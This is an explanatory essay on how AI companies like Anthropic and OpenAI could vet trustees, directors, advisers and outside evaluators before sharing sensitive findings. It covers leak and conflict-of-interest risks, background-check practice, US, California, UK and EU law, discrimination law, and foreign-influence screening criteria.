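# How AI companies can vet outside overseers before sharing sensitive findings

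## Who the outside overseers are and what vetting is meant to prevent

An outside overseer of an AI company is someone who does not work there but advises it, tests its models or helps to govern it. At the leading companies, including Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), these overseers include trustees, independent directors, advisers and external evaluators. Public information is not enough for their work, so they eventually need sensitive findings, meaning non-public results whose disclosure could help someone cause harm or steal a model. Examples include how far a model can help with building a biological weapon and where the company's defences against theft are weak.

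Before sharing sensitive findings with an outside overseer, a company may want to vet that person. Governments do this with a security clearance, in which officials investigate someone and then decide whether that person may see classified information. A company can only do private vetting, meaning checks that it or its contractors run without access to closed government records. How well private vetting can work depends a good deal on who the overseers are, because most of the usual methods were developed for employees.

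### The overseers and what they see

The most elaborate arrangement is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which means the trustees manage it to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The Trust owns a special class of Anthropic stock, Class T, which has no monetary value but carries the power to elect and remove certain directors. These directors make up a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing. The blogger loops, in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), counted four such seats out of seven in early October, one of them empty. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, according to the same filing. Those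 matters include the election of the other directors, but not of the Class T directors.

The Trust has five places and, at the latest report, four trustees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed them on 21 October:

- Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
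- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July
- Christopher Stubbs, the Harvard astrophysicist, who had just joined

The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees hold no equity in the company, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of Bernanke's appointment.

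Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a redacted Risk Report on the dangers of its models. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, its trustees receive the underlying report and the internal criticism of it, along with regular briefings on training, capability tests and safeguards. Ordinary staff get a lightly redacted version, and the company promises the full text only to some 200 or more employees. So a trustee who spends a few days a month on the role may well read findings that some of Anthropic's own engineers do not.

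OpenAI's outside overseers include its independent directors, such as Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency and joined the board in 2024. Such a director could reasonably ask for the results of dangerous-capability tests before a release, and for a frank account of how well the company guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model).

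Advisory councils have less formal power. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) lists among its members the former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. The company chooses what to show such advisers, but it is hard for them to give useful advice about a model's hacking ability without seeing some of the test results.

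Outside overseers also include evaluators such as METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes the material: performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. It did receive the private version of the Risk Report, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

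OpenAI gives its evaluators a different sort of access. The company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes lending them early versions of models before release, and sometimes "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, even a harmful one. Some evaluators could also read the model's written reasoning. This access poses an unusual security problem, because an evaluator who puts biology questions to a helpful-only model produces the sensitive findings and has them before the company does.

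### Leaks and bias

Vetting addresses two dangers, and it is easy to run them together.

One risk that vetting is meant to reduce is that findings get out. An overseer might talk too freely at dinner, sell a document, give in to threats against a relative, or have been working for a foreign intelligence service all along. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim, which the assessment quotes, was to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". But METR's researchers still know what they read, so Anthropic is relying on a handful of people it does not employ to keep quiet about things that it believes would help its competitors.

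Findings about security weaknesses get out too. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter had put both companies at or just below level 3 of five on a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, for how well a developer protects its model weights. As Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, explains, level 3 keeps out criminal gangs but does not reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. Who the two people were, and whether they were employees or outsiders, is not public. (There is also a fair argument that the public ought to know this. A leak can be a breach of trust and a public service at once, which is one reason to be careful about who gets to define "leaker".)

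The other danger is bias. A tie to the company, a rival or an investor can distort an overseer's judgement even if nothing leaks. A reviewer who hopes for next year's contract might soften a criticism, and a director with money in a competitor might push to delay a launch. Such a tie is usually called a conflict of interest. The term also covers ties that give someone a motive to misuse what they learn, so the two dangers can overlap. For example, a large stake in a rival gives an overseer a motive both to cast a biased vote and to pass on what they learn.

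Usually, though, whether someone can keep secrets is a separate question from whether they can judge the company impartially. A former diplomat might have a spotless record, no worrying foreign contacts and a habit of locking papers in a safe, but keep their savings in a fund that has bet heavily on the AI company. This person can be trusted with secrets but should not judge whether the next model is safe to sell, because they have a financial stake in the answer. A professor might have sound judgement, take no money from the industry and be willing to tell the chief executive that the safety case is nonsense, but put briefing papers at risk by forwarding them to a personal email account with a ten-year-old password.

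Stubbs is a real but mild example of a possible conflict of interest. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), he had earlier helped Harvard's arts and sciences faculty obtain access to AI models including Claude, and he remains a professor there and a member of the faculty's committee on generative AI. A search for criminal records or foreign contacts would not cover these ties, nor should it, because they have no bearing on whether he would leak. They belong in a conflict-of-interest review, and the reviewers might well find them trivial. A university's software contract is a much weaker conflict than a personal shareholding, and nothing in the reporting suggests that it has affected his judgement.

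The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A trustee with an interest in a cloud supplier can recuse themselves from the vote on the cloud contract and otherwise keep their role, but recusal does not help with a trustee who cannot keep a secret.

### Why an outsider is harder to vet than an employee

Companies monitor employees through the tools they work with. OpenAI advertised for a senior security investigator fluent in software that pools the company's security logs, detects sensitive data leaving, and flags people who start to behave out of character, according to a report on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). Under its scaling policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, including worrying conduct by insiders. OpenAI also has turnstiles and walled-off "tented spaces" in its offices.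 These measures are designed for people who work on the company's machines and in its buildings.

Shah runs a global health organisation, Fontaine runs a think tank, and Stubbs works on a university network that Anthropic does not control and has no business monitoring. Each uses another institution's email system and has a day job full of conferences and meetings with donors, students and foreign visitors. A security team would worry about an employee with that many outside contacts, yet having them is more or less what qualifies someone to be a trustee. A company can reduce the risk by lending a locked-down laptop or showing papers only in a room it controls, but these measures protect the documents and not what the trustee remembers of them.

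Companies also have less leverage over outside overseers than over employees. An employee who leaks could lose a salary and perhaps a fortune in stock. The trustees have no stock to lose, and although OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some decline. Reputation and a contract bind these overseers, but the contract can be looser than one might guess. In one of the sample clauses OpenAI has published, the duty of secrecy ends after two years for anything that is not a trade secret. I don't see a neat solution to this.

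 The lack of a stake makes the overseer independent, and it also leaves the company with little to withhold.

An overseer's duty may also conflict with the company's interests. After reading Anthropic's private material, METR publicly agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An engineer who asks for files outside their own project, compares notes with people elsewhere and writes up the company's failings looks like a potential leaker to a system designed to detect insider threats. Trustees and evaluators are supposed to do all of this, so methods that treat unusual curiosity as a warning sign will tend to flag the most diligent overseers.

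An overseer's rank makes vetting harder. 虎嗅网 reports that security officers recommend checking senior people's backgrounds, contacts and finances, even with lie detectors, but security teams have no veto over executives. The trustees elect most of the board that Anthropic's executives answer to, so a security officer would need confidence to say no to a trustee.

### The company as gatekeeper of its own overseers

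If the security officer is that confident, the company under oversight ends up choosing who may oversee it, which is the central problem. Security gives a firm that wants to keep out an awkward critic a very good excuse, because the firm can plead secrecy when asked for its reasons. Even without bad faith, a security team will lean towards refusal, because it gets blamed when a trustee leaks but not when an excellent candidate is turned away.

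Anthropic already has some say in who oversees it. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of an earlier appointment. Anthropic also selects the external reviewers of its Risk Reports, although since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve the choice (Anthropic 2026, policy history). The trust agreement is not public, as loops points out, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company can block a trustee on security grounds.

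Companies should still vet their overseers. An unscreened trustee is an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, and a stolen finding would also harm people outside the company. Anthropic has committed to giving external reviewers its Risk Reports with only the redactions that the law or its legal rights require, and it rules out withholding material merely "to reduce the risk of a leak". That rule is good for honest review, but it means that the security of a shared report depends heavily on the choice of reviewer.

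### What the companies have said in public

The threat of espionage became a public issue in the autumn of 2026. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room, and the Justice Department alleged contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. In November the chip company Nvidia lost its chief executive over an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board does not think company secrets were compromised and that China denies any espionage. According to Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm that Ma cites, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work so far in 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, while OpenAI had gone from nine to 22 in a year.

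These cases involve an employee and an executive, not a trustee, adviser or evaluator. The danger to outside overseers is therefore an inference, but it seems a fairly safe one. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma cites, says an approach may begin at a conference, over drinks or through a business introduction, and outside overseers attend many conferences.

The companies have said a little about their own staff. Constantin reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic says it expects to "continue to be targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and warns that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. OpenAI told the newspaper that it treats the protection of its technology, data and people "as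 a matter of national importance", a statement that describes no checks. Anthropic said in May 2025 that what was then its main security standard for advanced models did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Its reasoning concerned theft of the models rather than leaks of findings, but compromised insiders are among the people vetting is meant to catch.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published almost nothing about how they vet outsiders. In its original account of the Trust, Anthropic described choosing the first trustees through a year-long search and interview process for people with "thoughtfulness, strong character" and a deep understanding of AI. Its policy requires external reviewers to be expert, candid, free of conflicts of interest and bound by confidentiality, but doesn't mention background checks. In October 2024 Anthropic outlined a non-binding plan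 for "enhanced due diligence" on partners who need models with altered safeguards, who might include safety testers. The plan listed trustworthiness as a criterion but didn't explain how to establish it. OpenAI describes non-disclosure agreements and security controls for its assessors, and its job advert includes supply-chain partners among possible insider threats. Neither company has disclosed whether it runs background checks or foreign-influence screening on its trustees, independent directors, advisers or evaluators, or whether it has ever turned one away.

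## The private background check and the law that governs it

Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed what checks they run on trustees or evaluators, but screening firms sell background checks as a routine service, so what the two companies could learn is fairly clear. In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine technology companies, including these two, and asked, among other things, how each vets its personnel, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). The letters concerned employees with ties to China. Outside overseers are a harder case because most American law on background checks depends on whether the person is an employee.

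### What a check consists of

A check usually starts with a form. The candidate lists present and former names, date of birth, past addresses, degrees and jobs, and signs to let a screening firm make enquiries. Many universities and employers release nothing without that signature. The rest of the search relies on what the candidate lists, so a screener who does not know about three years in Singapore will probably not look there.

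The firm then confirms the candidate's identity. It compares a passport or driving licence with the person and, in the United States, searches credit-bureau files for the names and addresses linked to the Social Security number. This search can reveal an address that the candidate left out, or a number that belongs to someone else. It works badly for people who arrived in the country recently and have no credit history, and someone using a stolen identity with good papers may get through. Confirming identity is unnecessary for someone as well known as Ben Bernanke, but it matters more for a contractor whom an evaluation group hired over video last month.

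Degrees are easy to confirm if they are American, and slower if a registrar abroad has to answer a letter. Former employers often confirm only dates and a job title, for fear of a lawsuit. So this step catches an invented doctorate but seldom a bad departure, and it does not reveal a job that the candidate never listed. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, gives the example of a technology company that takes on someone who is drawing a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. (Tom Lyons spent a career at the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps American companies and universities defend themselves against economic espionage.)

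No American register of convictions is both complete and generally open to private companies. Screening firms buy bulk data from courts and prisons, search it for the person's name, and ideally confirm any match at the county courthouse. They miss convictions in places that do not supply data, records that a judge has sealed, and most foreign convictions. Common names also produce false matches. In 2021 a California appeal court ruled that courts in the state may not let the public search their electronic criminal indexes by date of birth or driving-licence number, so a screener who looks up a common name in San Francisco may have to rule out a list of other people one at a time.

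Criminal records can also be out of date. Joseph Cross applied in 2024 to volunteer at two events at his daughters' school in Minnesota. According to the complaint summarised in the U.S. District Court, District of Minnesota's *Cross v. Corporate Security Solutions, Inc* (2025), the screening firm reported a pending felony charge, although Cross had been acquitted in July 2022. The school turned him down. He showed it the court records and applied twice more, and the firm repeated the error each time. Double counting can also make one offence look like several. Covington's *Fair Credit Reporting Act Update* (2025) describes a 2024 opinion in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, objected to reports that list one conviction several times or include several stages of the same case.

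Court dockets show civil lawsuits and bankruptcies. Federal cases are in PACER, an online system open to anyone who pays, while state cases are spread across thousands of local courts. These records can reveal accusations by former business partners and debts that might tempt someone to sell what they know. Arbitrations and confidential settlements leave little trace, and a rich person in financial trouble may look solvent until they first miss a payment.

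The U.S. Code also limits how far back a screening firm can report. The firm must leave out bankruptcies after ten years, and arrests and civil suits after seven years or once the statute of limitations expires, whichever is later. Convictions have no federal time limit, though California generally imposes one of seven years. The federal limits don't apply to a job that pays $75,000 or more. A firm may therefore report a 12-year-old fraud suit against a well-paid engineer, but it would have to omit such a suit from a report on an unpaid outside adviser, if the same rules govern that check. The company's own staff could still find the suit in the court docket.

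Searching sanctions lists takes seconds. The US, UK and EU publish the names of people and companies they have sanctioned, and software compares the candidate's name with them. Different spellings of Arabic, Russian or Chinese names produce both misses and false matches. The bigger limitation is that the lists contain only people a government has already publicly named, and a competent intelligence service is unlikely to send one of them.

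Searching press and social media is the least orderly part of the check and often the most informative. An analyst may find an old scandal, an undisclosed business partner or a habit of posting other people's confidential documents. The analyst can't see private accounts, and California bars employers from demanding applicants' passwords to them. An analyst who can't read Korean will also miss coverage in Korean newspapers. Social media also reveals a candidate's religion, health and politics, which decision-makers are better off not knowing. Someone else can read the posts and pass on only what is relevant to the role.

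Referees are the best source on whether someone is discreet. Former colleagues may have learned not to confide in the candidate, which a court search would not show. Candidates tend to name people who like them, so a careful interviewer asks each referee who else worked with the candidate and calls those people too. Anyone interviewed may be guarded or hold a grudge. Even so, for a role that largely involves reading secrets and keeping them, an hour with two former colleagues is probably more useful than a search of another database.

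### Director due diligence and Larry Summers

A standard pre-employment check consists mostly of database searches. A firm can often finish it within days, and the result is "clear" or a list of hits. For the deeper due diligence that companies commission on directors, an analyst reads the court filings, traces the companies in which the candidate has held shares or office, searches the press in several languages, and talks to former partners. American securities rules also require a company that sells shares to the public to disclose certain bankruptcies, criminal cases and findings of securities violations involving its directors over the past ten years, where these bear on a director's ability or integrity. Directors therefore fill in long questionnaires. These rules don't cover an ordinary adviser or an outside evaluator.

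Most trustees and directors would pass the standard check, since people who reach such senior positions seldom have fake degrees. Anything that counts against them is more likely to be in a newspaper or in somebody's memory, and someone would still have to decide whether it matters once a search has found it.

Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary and president of Harvard, joined OpenAI's board in November 2023 and left it on 19 November 2025. *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025) describes his departure as part of a wider retreat from public roles after US lawmakers released documents about the financier Jeffrey Epstein. According to Fortune's *Larry Summers to step back from public commitments* (2025), emails showed that Summers had stayed on friendly terms with Epstein long after Epstein pleaded guilty to soliciting prostitution in 2008. Summers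 said he was "deeply ashamed" and resigned two days later, and OpenAI's board said it respected his decision (Hutchinson, 2025, *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations*).

Much of this was public when OpenAI appointed Summers. Harvard had published a review of its own links with Epstein in 2020. In May 2023, six months before the appointment, the Wall Street Journal reported from Epstein's papers that Summers and Epstein had planned more than a dozen meetings between 2013 and 2016, and that Summers had asked for help raising $1 million for a project of his wife's. Summers expressed regret for the contact through a spokesperson. Harvard reopened an inquiry into his connections on the day he left OpenAI's board (Kruesi and Ramer, 2025).

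An ordinary press search in November 2023 would have found that the relationship continued after the conviction. The emails added tone and embarrassing detail to that public fact, but the full correspondence was private, and no private check could lawfully have obtained it unless someone who held it cooperated.

There is no public record of what OpenAI's negotiators knew about Summers. They chose him as part of the deal that brought Sam Altman back as chief executive. That deal came within five days of the previous board's decision to fire Altman, which left little time for due diligence. Perhaps nobody looked into Summers, and a better search would have fixed the problem. Or perhaps the negotiators knew and decided his experience mattered more, in which case more searching would have changed nothing. Summers's resignation doesn't show which explanation is right. There is also no public evidence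 that he mishandled OpenAI's information, so the case is about reputation and judgement rather than leaks.

### Whether federal law protects someone who is not an employee

The main federal law on private background checks is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers much more than credit. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Use of Consumer Reports* (2010), from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), long the Act's main enforcer, says that a "consumer report" may consist of criminal-record information and contain nothing about credit. The Act applies when an outside firm compiles the report. It mostly does not apply when a company's own staff look up court records and ring referees. The FTC's *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011) says that the Act does apply when a screening firm rings the referees for an employer.

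When a company wants a report for "employment purposes", the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* requires the following:

1. The company tells the candidate in writing that it may obtain a report, in a document that contains nothing else.
2. The candidate agrees in writing.
3. The company certifies to the screening firm that it will follow these rules and will not use the report to break equal-opportunity law.
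4. Before it turns the candidate down because of anything in the report, the company hands over a copy and a summary of the candidate's rights.

A separate section of the U.S. Code also requires the company, after a refusal, to notify the candidate of the right to get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. The fourth step matters most because it gives someone in Cross's position a chance to point out the acquittal before the company decides. AI companies may not skip this step, however sensitive the role, although federal agencies may in some national-security investigations.

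All of this depends on what "employment purposes" means. The Act defines them as evaluating someone for employment, promotion, reassignment or retention "as an employee". Read literally, that definition leaves out trustees, most advisers and outside directors.

FTC staff have long read the phrase more broadly. The FTC's *Section 603(h) of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (1998) is a letter to a lawyer who thought that the Act did not cover self-employed truck drivers. Staff disagreed because the trucking company was using the reports to decide whom to take on, as the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *Are You Background Checking Your Contractors?* explains. The FTC's 2011 staff report extended the reasoning to title insurance agents and to volunteers at non-profit organisations, on the grounds that Congress meant the Act to protect people broadly.

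Several courts have rejected this view. In *Johnson v. Sherwin-Williams Company* (U.S. District Court, Northern District of Ohio, 2015), Thomas Johnson had applied to install floors for the company's customers as a subcontractor. The company sent him the background report, which listed burglary convictions, with its rejection, not before. Judge Dan Polster dismissed the case because Johnson had signed papers describing him as an independent contractor, so the employment rules did not apply. Polster gave the FTC staff's letters no weight. A federal judge in Iowa followed the same reasoning in 2018 but allowed some discovery on whether the man in that case really was a contractor, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2018), which calls the issue unsettled.

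Volunteers have a weaker claim than contractors. Both sides cite *Hoke v. Retail Credit*, a 1975 appeals court decision about a report on a doctor to a state medical board. The decision helps self-employed professionals because the court did not require an ordinary job. But the court also tied "employment" to activities that produce income, and *FTC Says Screening of Volunteers Is for Employment Purposes Under the FCRA*, a blog post from a screening company, objects that volunteering does not produce income. On this reading, a paid evaluator might have the right to see a report in advance, while an unpaid adviser with access to the same findings would not.

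The statute's wording seems to support the courts' reading over the FTC's, and a trustee who can remove directors is even less like an employee than a truck driver is. Many evaluators, however, are employed by another organisation. According to the FTC's staff report, a check on a contractor's employee who needs a security clearance is for employment purposes, and losing an assignment because of the background report is an adverse action even if the person's pay stays the same. If METR, for example, commissioned a report on one of its own researchers and took that researcher off an Anthropic project because of it, METR would have good reason to follow all four steps. The position is less clear if Anthropic orders the report.

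Someone outside the employment rules still has some protection. In the *Cross* case, the screening firm argued that a check on a volunteer was not a consumer report. Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the school had not been considering Cross for employment, but she let his federal claim proceed because it was enough that the firm had plausibly collected its data for employers or expected them to use it. A screening firm may therefore have to take reasonable care that its report on an unpaid trustee is accurate, even if the AI company does not have to give the trustee an advance copy. Provinzino ruled only on whether the claim could proceed, so the firm can raise the argument again.

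Consent is also hard to avoid. A screening firm may supply a consumer report only for a purpose on the Act's list. If the purpose is not employment, the company needs another, and the obvious choice is the written instructions of the person concerned. (There is a purpose for business deals that the consumer initiates, but a company that approaches a former central banker can hardly claim that the banker started it.)

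Given the uncertainty, SHRM, an association for human-resources managers, reports in *Does the FCRA Apply to Background Checks for Independent Contractors?* that experts advise a hybrid approach to compliance, to avoid liability if a supposed contractor turns out to be an employee. For an AI company with a handful of trustees, following the employment steps for everyone would cost almost nothing. The damages at stake are also small, since claims often seek $100 to $1,000 for each person screened, according to the employment law firm Littler. The better reason to follow the steps is that screening firms make mistakes, and the candidate is usually the first to spot them.

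### California's act and the counterintelligence objection

Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, so they must also account for California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. The act covers information about someone's character, reputation or way of life however a firm obtained it, whereas federal law calls a report "investigative" only if it is based on interviews. A violation can cost $10,000 or the actual loss, whichever is greater.

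An employer must disclose the nature and scope of the investigation in a separate document, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024). The disclosure must also name the screening firm and explain that the candidate can inspect the firm's file, according to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*. Candidates can ask for a copy of the finished report whether or not they get the job. An employer that does the check itself avoids only some of these requirements, because section 1786.53 of the California Civil Code requires it to share the public records it gathers.

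In April 2026 Lyons told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties in effect stop companies from running foreign-influence checks, since a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He asked Congress to override the state law and give technology companies federal authority to run the checks. His concern has some merit, because a report might name a former colleague who voiced a suspicion, or reveal which of a candidate's contacts the investigators had found and which they had missed. Knowing which contacts were found or missed would help a foreign agent much more than an honest candidate.

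Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* treats the California act as a real obstacle and proposes two narrower solutions. The government could keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation about access. Or Congress could override the disclosure procedures for defined sensitive AI roles and leave the state's other protections in place.

The first reason to keep the duties is that reports can contain errors. If a screening firm confuses a candidate with a namesake at a Chinese military university, a candidate who never sees the report cannot correct it and may keep losing roles to the same mistake without knowing why. In its findings for the Act, California's legislature acknowledged that screening firms had come to play a vital role in employment decisions, and reasoned that people who automatically receive reports about themselves notice identity theft sooner.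 Secret reports would also make it easier for a company to keep out a critic on security grounds.

Lyons also leaves out some of the law in his testimony, and he gives no example of a company that dropped a check because of the California act. The disclosure rule in section 1786.16 of the Civil Code makes an exception where an employer already suspects the person of wrongdoing, so a company with real grounds to suspect an employee of spying need not warn them first. Federal law, which his proposal does not address, separately requires a company to give a job candidate a copy of a screening firm's report before rejecting them because of it. If Congress overrode only California's rule on copies, companies could withhold reports from the people they accepted but would still have to show them to the people they wanted to reject, the group Lyons is worried about.

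The obstacle may not exist for trustees and unpaid advisers. The California Civil Code defines "employment purposes" in nearly the same words as the federal Act, including "as an employee". A California court might read those words more broadly, but if it followed the Ohio decision, the employment disclosures would not apply to an outside overseer. A company could then run the check that Lyons wants without any change in the law, but the overseer would lose the protection the disclosures provide.

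### Criminal records in the UK and the EU

European data-protection law, by contrast, protects anyone whose data an organisation handles, whether or not they are paid. It can apply to an American AI company if, for instance, its London or Dublin office runs the check.

Under Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may process data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The rules therefore vary by country, and a signed consent form may not be enough. In one case, the television producer Endemol Shine Finland asked a Finnish court to tell it orally about any criminal proceedings against a contestant. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an oral answer from the court's files still counts as processing, and that a court may not give such information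 to someone who hasn't shown a specific reason for needing it. An American-style broad search of court records would be hard to reconcile with that ruling.

The UK kept Article 10 after leaving the EU and lists the permitted grounds, including consent, in the Data Protection Act 2018. The UK regulator doubts that job applicants can consent freely when refusing may lose them the job, though a retired judge who can easily turn down an advisory seat can consent more freely. In England and Wales, a company can ask for a basic certificate from the Disclosure and Barring Service, which covers unspent convictions (those a person must still declare when asked). Fuller certificates are available only for roles specified by law, such as work with children, and advising an AI company is not in itself one of them.

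The 2018 Act makes it a crime to get round this by telling candidates to request their own police file and hand it over. The offence covers contracts for services as well as jobs, so it protects a British consultant who tests models even if they are not an employee.

### Discrimination law

Three American laws limit what a company may do with the results. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more employees to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Turning someone down because they were born in Iran would break it. A blanket ban on people with convictions might also break it if the ban shuts out one racial group more than others and the company cannot show that the job requires it. The law exempts positions that a statute or presidential order subjects to national-security requirements, but a company's own security policy does not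 create such an exemption.

Title VII protects employees and job applicants. Many federal courts will not treat a volunteer as an employee unless the volunteer receives significant pay or benefits, while others look at the whole relationship. In *Clackamas Gastroenterology Associates v. Wells* (2003), a disability-discrimination case, the Supreme Court said that the main test for people at the top of an organisation is whether the organisation controls them. An unpaid trustee who helps choose the board would probably not qualify as an employee under either the pay test or the control test.

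Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, is more useful to an outsider. It gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts regardless of race, and courts apply it to independent contractors. The Supreme Court has read "race" to include ancestry and ethnic characteristics, so the law covers a refusal based on someone's Chinese ancestry but not one based solely on their country of birth. The claimant must show that the company would have decided differently if not for their race, and must have an actual or prospective contract. A paid evaluator meets the contract requirement. An unpaid adviser who exchanges promises with the company in a written agreement can argue that the agreement is a contract, but an honorary title alone would probably not be enough.

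The third law, 8 U.S.C. 1324b, bars employers from discriminating by citizenship in hiring and firing. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most recent permanent residents, but not someone on a temporary work visa. A company may insist on citizenship only where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, so general caution is not enough. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle the Justice Department's claim that it had put extra burdens on non-citizen recruits in the name of export-control compliance. Like Title VII, this law concerns employment, so a trustee or an unpaid adviser can hardly rely on it.

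Suppose an AI company runs a background check on a professor who was born in Shanghai and holds a green card, then rejects her. If she had applied for a job as an engineer, she could invoke Title VII and section 1981, and possibly the citizenship rule, depending on how long she had been eligible for naturalisation. If she had applied for an unpaid advisory seat, she would probably have only section 1981, and then only if there was a prospective contract and she could prove that her ancestry was the deciding reason. If the company told her only that it did not appoint people born in China, federal law might give her no remedy.

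## Screening for foreign influence

Foreign-influence screening means checking whether a person's contacts, money, duties or family ties could let a foreign state pressure or direct them. An ordinary background check covers little of this. County court records will not show that a candidate's brother works for a ministry in Tehran, and a sanctions search will not show that the candidate holds an unpaid professorship in Shanghai.

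No legal standard specifically covers how AI companies screen outside overseers for foreign influence, but US officials have written detailed criteria for people who need a security clearance, employees of foreign companies that handle American weapons technology, and scientists who apply for federal grants. A company could borrow any of these three sets, but a candidate who passes under one can fail under another.

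### What screeners look for

Screeners are mainly looking for four kinds of tie:

- Family or property within a foreign state's reach. The police can visit a candidate's parents, or a court can freeze a flat that the candidate owns.
- Payment by a foreign state, such as a salary, a research grant or a consulting fee.
- Divided duties. Someone who openly advises a foreign government on AI has a duty to be useful to it.
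- Undisclosed posts. A part-time professorship may be harmless, but hiding it looks bad and gives anyone who knows about it some leverage.

Family ties are unusual because the candidate did nothing to create the risk and can do little to remove it. For example, a professor who can resign from a post in Beijing still has no way to make her parents emigrate.

The simplest screen would go by nationality or birthplace. Besides being unfair, and often illegal for employees, it would miss people. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist born in Philadelphia, would have passed. A jury convicted him after he lied to Pentagon investigators about his part in a Chinese talent programme, according to Navy Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). (A talent programme is a scheme through which a state recruits experts, usually with money or a title.)

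The alternative is to screen candidates by their contacts and conduct: whom they deal with, who pays them, where they travel and what they have concealed. This test can still take account of the country involved. By November 2024, the National Institutes of Health had recorded 657 allegations of improper foreign influence on the research it funds, and 570 of them involved China, according to *Research Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. These are allegations, and they partly reflect where people were looking, but it would be odd to treat a contact in China exactly like one in Norway.

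Screeners can judge people individually and still approve most of them. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories include those that design nuclear weapons, rejects about 10% of foreign nationals' requests for access to its sites, according to a speaker from a laboratory contractor in the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025).

Export law does restrict access by nationality. According to Just Security, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A biological or cyber evaluation could release controlled information to whoever runs it, so an AI company may need a licence before a Chinese citizen runs one, even if that person's contacts raise no concerns. The rule does not apply to people with green cards.

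### The clearance guidelines

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (SEAD 4), which took effect in June 2017, set out thirteen guidelines for deciding who may hold a US security clearance. Two of them concern foreign ties.

Guideline B, on foreign influence, covers contact with relatives, friends and colleagues who are foreign citizens or live abroad. Such contact is a problem only if it creates a "heightened risk" of manipulation, pressure or coercion. The official deciding the case considers which country is involved and whether it has a record of targeting Americans to get sensitive information. Living with someone who creates a risk also falls under the guideline, whatever that person's citizenship. So do substantial property or business interests abroad, failure to report foreign ties, and signs that foreign representatives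 are trying to make the candidate vulnerable.

Any of the following can mitigate the concern:

- The contacts' country, jobs and activities make it unlikely that the candidate will ever have to choose between them and the United States.
- The candidate feels little obligation to the foreign person or country, or has such deep and long-standing ties to the United States that they would put it first.
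- The contact is too casual and infrequent to create much risk.
- The contact is part of US government business, or the agency has approved it.
- The candidate has promptly reported contacts, requests and threats as the agency requires.
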